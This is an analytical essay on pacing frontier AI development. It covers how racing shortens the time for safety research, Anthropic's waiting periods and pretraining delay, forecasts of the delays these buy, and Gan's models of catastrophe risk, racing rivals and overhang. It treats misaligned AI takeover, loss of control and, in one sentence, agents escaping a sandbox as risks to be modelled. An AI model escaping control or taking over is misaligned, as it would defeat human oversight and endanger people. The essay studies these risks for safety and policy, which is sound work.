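Companies may plan to have each generation of models help make the next one safe. One argument against racing is that it cuts the time each generation has for this. Suppose every generation is twice as productive at safety research as the one before. With a new generation every six months, four generations do

$$6 \times (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 90$$

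months of work, at the first generation's pace, before the fifth arrives. If competition shortens the interval to three months, they do only 45. The rising productivity doesn't compensate, because the same four generations do the work in both cases.

Racing reduces the time for safety research even more if researchers need time to adapt to each new model. If adapting takes one month, shortening the interval between models from six months to three cuts the useful time per model from five months to two, a 60% reduction.

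The argument assumes that the danger depends on how capable the models are rather than on the date. Faster development produces more safety work by a given date. After one year, the fast schedule has produced 45 months' worth and the slow one only 6 × (1 + 2) = 18. Somebody who expects a reckless rival to build the fifth generation on a fixed date might therefore prefer to go faster. But if the main risk comes from the fifth generation itself, whoever builds it, the right comparison is between the amounts of safety work done before that generation arrives, which are 45 months' worth on the fast schedule and 90 on the slow one.

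A company could make up for the shorter interval by assigning twice as many agents to safety, or by reserving each new model for safety work at first. With either choice, it would risk falling behind rivals that use their agents to improve capabilities.

### Whether windows shrink, vanish or matter less

Windows have not become shorter so far. The present one had lasted 27 months by December 2026, compared with 22 for the previous one, although AI sped up research during much of the past year. But capability is now rising faster. Epoch AI's trend rates are 6 index points a year for the previous window and 14 for the present one, which implies a rise of about 11 points between ChatGPT and o1 and more than 30 since then. A safety method has therefore had to keep working through almost three times as much improvement in models of the same basic design.

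The next window could well be shorter. If new designs arrive as algorithms improve, and algorithms now improve two to three times as fast, research that once took 22 months would take between 7 and 11. Several of the lags for chat models and agents were longer than that. This estimate is rough because a jump also depends on luck and on enough computing power to make a new idea work.

If the acceleration compounded, the windows for safety work would become too short to be useful. Cotra describes a naive extrapolation of METR's findings that leads to superintelligence within a year. The January forecast cites an estimate by the research group Forethought that there is about a 60% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, more than three years of progress will happen in less than one. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic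 redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Computing power for experiments could still become a bottleneck, and OpenAI expects it may matter more as other limits disappear.

For safety research that agents can score and repeat easily, calendar time already matters less than it did. In Anthropic's April trial, five days of work by agents beat a week of human work by a wide margin. Time matters more for independent testing and release decisions, which still depend on people. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by 15 July. Anthropic announced on 10 November, almost four months later, that it had met the threshold. That gap is less than a fifth of a 22-month window but would be more than half of a seven-month one.

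Nobody knows whether safety research as a whole is gaining or losing ground, because nobody has published a measured value of s to compare with METR's estimate of c. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track both, most simply by surveying safety and capability staff separately and by testing AI on both kinds of research. On Cotra's assumptions, a safety team with ten times as much labour would work about 3.2 times as fast. That speedup would be well above a doubling of the overall pace of capability progress, but only slightly above a tripling of the pace at which algorithms improve.

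## Deliberate slowdowns as a substitute for natural ones

If automated research makes windows too short for safety work, companies or governments could try to lengthen them by deliberately slowing capability progress, which is called pacing. AI has not clearly had a real slowdown since 2012, because capability kept rising through every consolidation phase. Earlier windows therefore give only indirect evidence of what safety researchers would achieve during one.

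### From a six-month pause to tools for pacing

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but developers kept training larger models.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 people who work for frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, because competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The signatories, who include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that this works only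 internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

In September, Amodei argued for a slowdown. In his view, a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or do much deception or hacking, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what works and what goes wrong, so an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He came to see this as urgent because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the break-in at Hugging Face.

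The history of safety research supports part of this argument. Nobody in 2023 could have studied agents that escape from a sandbox. But researchers learned about sycophancy, reward models and superposition from models of that time or earlier. Nearly two-thirds of the papers and posts in the LessWrong study needed no frontier model. Six more months in 2023 would have helped, but mostly with problems other than the ones that now worry Amodei most.

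### What Anthropic announced in November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic became the first company to quantify its own slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to slow down enough to get through the current period safely.

One of Anthropic's measures is an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let a government agency lengthen it.

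Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These transfers could matter more than the six weeks, since they both speed up safety research and slow capability research. Investors did not seem to object, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

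A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would now spend its computing power on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter thought someone inside the company would probably speak out if the delay were a sham. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and they may be able to settle the question.

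A waiting period needs precise rules, because developers train a model continuously and can save a copy, called a checkpoint, at any time. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes the following procedure:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights.
2. For a fixed number of days, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The period could start at 10 days and rise to 90.
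3. Training of the model continues in the meantime.
4. When the period ends, the company's staff may use the checkpoint for other work.

The rule would apply once a checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that is already causing damage. annawang decided against also blocking training, partly because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

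A deliberate delay gives testers time even if it hardly slows the industry. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, so a 14-day delay would cover roughly one such test. With 60 to 90 days, testers could also investigate a worrying result and check whether a fix worked.

### How much time these measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, built a model of how fast AI would advance once it automates AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses it to estimate how far a waiting period would push back two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The first two delay columns below show Lifland's medians, and the last shows Gould and Bostock's estimates.

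| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3½ to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. The delays can still be longer than a single wait, because the rule applies to every new model and slower research also delays later models.

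The pretraining delay has even less effect. Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

The two sets of results agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also describes the uncertainty as high. His estimate for the longer wait is generous in one respect, because it assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

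Even if the estimates are too low by half, a 60-day wait would not produce the year or two that Amodei wants, which is about three to six times 126 days. It would also be shorter than the lags of recent safety methods. Deliberative alignment took seven months to pass an independent test, and training agents not to cheat took over two years.

Lifland thinks a year or two would not be enough either. The AI Futures Project believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI does much of the safety research. It would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei appears to expect that good choices at home can make the risk very small. The disagreement is largely about how hard alignment will be, which nobody can yet measure.

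### Carlsmith's case for restraint

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that people can support the ability to slow down without agreeing on how long a slowdown should last. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

The argument is that at each stage of development, researchers need time to learn how to build the next stage safely. If this takes longer than the stage lasts, developers must either wait or go ahead with a system they don't know how to control. Automating alignment research reduces the time needed, but the AI systems doing it need time too. Someone can reject the argument by denying that the work could realistically take too long, but anyone who accepts that it could and still rules out restraint has no plan for surviving if it does.

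In practice, a government that isn't sure whether it will need to slow AI down can still prepare to do so, much as the July statement asks. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". Governments may have limited time to prepare. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper, warns that they could lose the ability to restrain AI as suitable hardware spreads, algorithms improve or somebody releases a catastrophically dangerous model.

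A deliberate slowdown is feasible largely because frontier AI needs enormous numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Algorithms are much harder to control. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a hidden data centre could do what would have taken nine at the start. An agreement that limits only chips would therefore gradually weaken.

An international agreement is also harder to design if it does more than stop all development. To pace development, it should allow safety research to continue and let developers move on once a system is safe enough. Somebody then has to judge whether a system is safe enough, and Carlsmith expects that countries will find it difficult to share that judgement without also sharing their algorithms. Such an agreement could also put development under the control of a few powerful institutions. Carlsmith is most worried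 about this concentration of power and about unwisely giving up ground to authoritarian governments, but still thinks people should try hard to make restraint possible.

### How safety knowledge builds up in Gan's model

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out what a slowdown would have to achieve under explicit assumptions. Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

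The model treats safety knowledge as a stock. Research adds to it, and everything in the stock protects later models as well as the current one. The danger per month, or hazard, is

$$\lambda = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\,\right] e^{-S}$$

Here F is the capability of the best model, Ḟ is how fast capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. h(F) is the danger per month of having a model with capability F in use. k(F) is the danger per step of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. This second danger depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers in the same proportion, and adding ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to S halves them.

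A slowdown without safety research increases the total risk, because the models already in use remain dangerous during the extra time. Suppose those models pose a 1% risk each month and the next step adds 2%. If the step takes three months, the total risk is about 3 + 2 = 5%. If it takes six, the total is about 6 + 2 = 8%. The extra three months are worthwhile only if research done in that time removes more than 3 percentage points of risk from this step and later ones combined.

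Gan then supposes that a regulator makes two promises. One is a ceiling on the hazard of 0.0492 a month, or a chance of about 5%. The other is a deadline, under which no level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so that a rival cannot overtake. A short calculation shows when both promises are possible:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of at least 2.82 a month. (A rate can be greater than 1. At this one, the catastrophe would come after 11 days on average.)
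2. That is about 57 times the ceiling. Since log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8, safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times.
3. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take 5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months.
4. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months, so there is enough time.
5. If safety research is less than 17 ÷ 30 ≈ 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it needs more than 30 months, and no policy can keep both promises.

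Passing this test is not sufficient, because the company also needs computing power to develop the models. Gan's solution is to learn first and then replay the original development:

1. For 12 months, the company stops capability research and puts all its computing power into safety research.
2. Its computing power doubles every six months, so by the end of the year it has four times as much.
3. It then follows the original development path exactly one year late. This used to take half of its computing power and now takes an eighth.
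4. The other seven-eighths continue to go into safety research until the final model is ready in month 30.

This policy fulfills both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Between 57% and 69%, the calculations do not determine whether any policy would work.

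Customers would get nothing for the whole 30 months, and few companies would volunteer for that. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version needs only 7.5 months of learning and then gives customers 39% of the computing power. Customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years, and the chance of catastrophe is again 8%.

### What would change Gan's results

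The policy depends heavily on safety knowledge transferring from early models to later ones, because much of the learning happens on the first models while most of the danger comes from the last. If half of that knowledge stops working as capability rises, learning first requires safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. Losses of that size are plausible. RLHF carried over to reasoning models almost intact, but most tools for looking inside image classifiers were of little use on language models.

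The model can also be used to examine whether a slowdown should wait for better systems to study. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting immediately remains best even if stronger AI systems make safety research three times as productive by the end. If half of the early knowledge is also lost, waiting until the tenth month is better, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that productivity has risen much more than threefold since 2023. For the period ahead, though, the model gives little reason to delay a slowdown until there are better systems to study.

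Waiting periods do less well in the model. Gan studies a rule that makes developers do capability research with models from 21 months earlier, a far longer lag than Anthropic's. The rule slows progress most near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. Across ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, its effect on that risk ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall, so the value of a waiting period depends mainly on what people do during it.

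Most of the important inputs are judgements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the 12-month deadline. It also guessed that the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated this arrangement as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to lower the risk to 40%. The figure of 2.9 months per halving comes from that calculation, not from measurements of actual research. The growth of computing power and the benefit of moving more of it into safety are Gan's own assumptions.

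Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10%. Lower estimates do not change the 57% and 69% thresholds if the regulator lowers the ceiling in the same proportion. If the ceiling stays the same, both promises become easier to keep.

The thresholds show that the most helpful measurement would be how much danger a month of safety research removes. A regulator who cannot rule out that safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes cannot honestly promise to meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Nobody has measured this productivity or how much AI speeds up the research.

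### The overhang objection

A slowdown could make later progress more sudden. In the 2023 debate, Belrose argued that a pause on training would probably not affect chip development. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, computing becomes 16 times cheaper in ten years. If the pause then ended all at once, developers could immediately train much larger models, and researchers would have less chance to find faults in one generation before the next arrived. Ending the pause gradually would help, but Belrose doubted that governments would manage it.

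This overhang grows with the length of the slowdown. At Belrose's rate, the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.3 in one year and 1.7 in two. The objection is therefore much stronger against the slowdown of many years that the AI Futures Project wants than against Amodei's year or two.

Prices are only part of the overhang, because companies also keep buying more chips. In Gan's scenario, a company's computing power quadruples in a year. If the company could use all of it for capability research on the day a 12-month pause ended, even that short a pause would leave a considerable overhang.

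Gan replies that growing computing power also frees resources for safety. Under the learn-and-replay policy, the company repeats its old research programme at the old pace and gives the extra chips to safety, so they don't speed up development. This works only if the limit on capability research stays in place after the pause. If a regulator lifts it too early, the computing power set aside for safety becomes an overhang again.

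Without such a limit, Gan's model shows that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything about safety. The company catches up afterwards, so it spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. This result depends on assuming that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. Belrose objects that fast steps are more dangerous, and Gan accepts that the result could then reverse. The best evidence on this point favours Belrose, because safety researchers already have difficulty finding new faults when capability rises quickly.

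Better algorithms can build up during a pause, just as chips can, because researchers may keep having ideas and apply them all when the pause ends. This is another reason annawang's proposal lets training continue. A steady limit on pace should leave a smaller overhang than a complete stop followed by a sudden restart.

### Rivals who do not slow down

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. In a second model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three companies compete to develop the most advanced AI. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. Going faster improves a company's chance of winning the market, but all three share the extra danger, so each goes faster than they would jointly choose.

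In Gan's model, the racing companies get through the same period of development in 18 months. A common rule that served their joint interests would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less. Gan set the strength of competition to produce the assumed racing speed, so the 18 months are an input to the model, not evidence about real companies.

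Existing rules do not address the speed of AI development. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, although the audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work. Even requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the modeled chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%.

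A common rule for American companies would not slow down Chinese ones. Amodei writes that leading American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. On either estimate, the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, and a year is the low end of the time Amodei wants. He would preserve the lead with chip export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Lifland concludes that gaining the many years he considers necessary would probably require an international agreement.

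Amodei argues that Anthropic should stay at the front because a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leader also pulls others into a faster race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low to justify this. Amodei concedes that the strategy works to some extent from second place. If so, Anthropic could slow down more than it has without losing all of its influence.

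The effect of slowing down alone depends on who would take the lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if a careful company builds it quickly, and 60% if a less careful rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 points. But if slowing down raised the careful company's chance to, say, 90%, and the company lost its lead only a quarter of the time, the overall chance would be 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%, slightly better than racing. A slowdown that is short compared with the company's lead can therefore make sense without an agreement, while a longer one needs rivals to slow down too.
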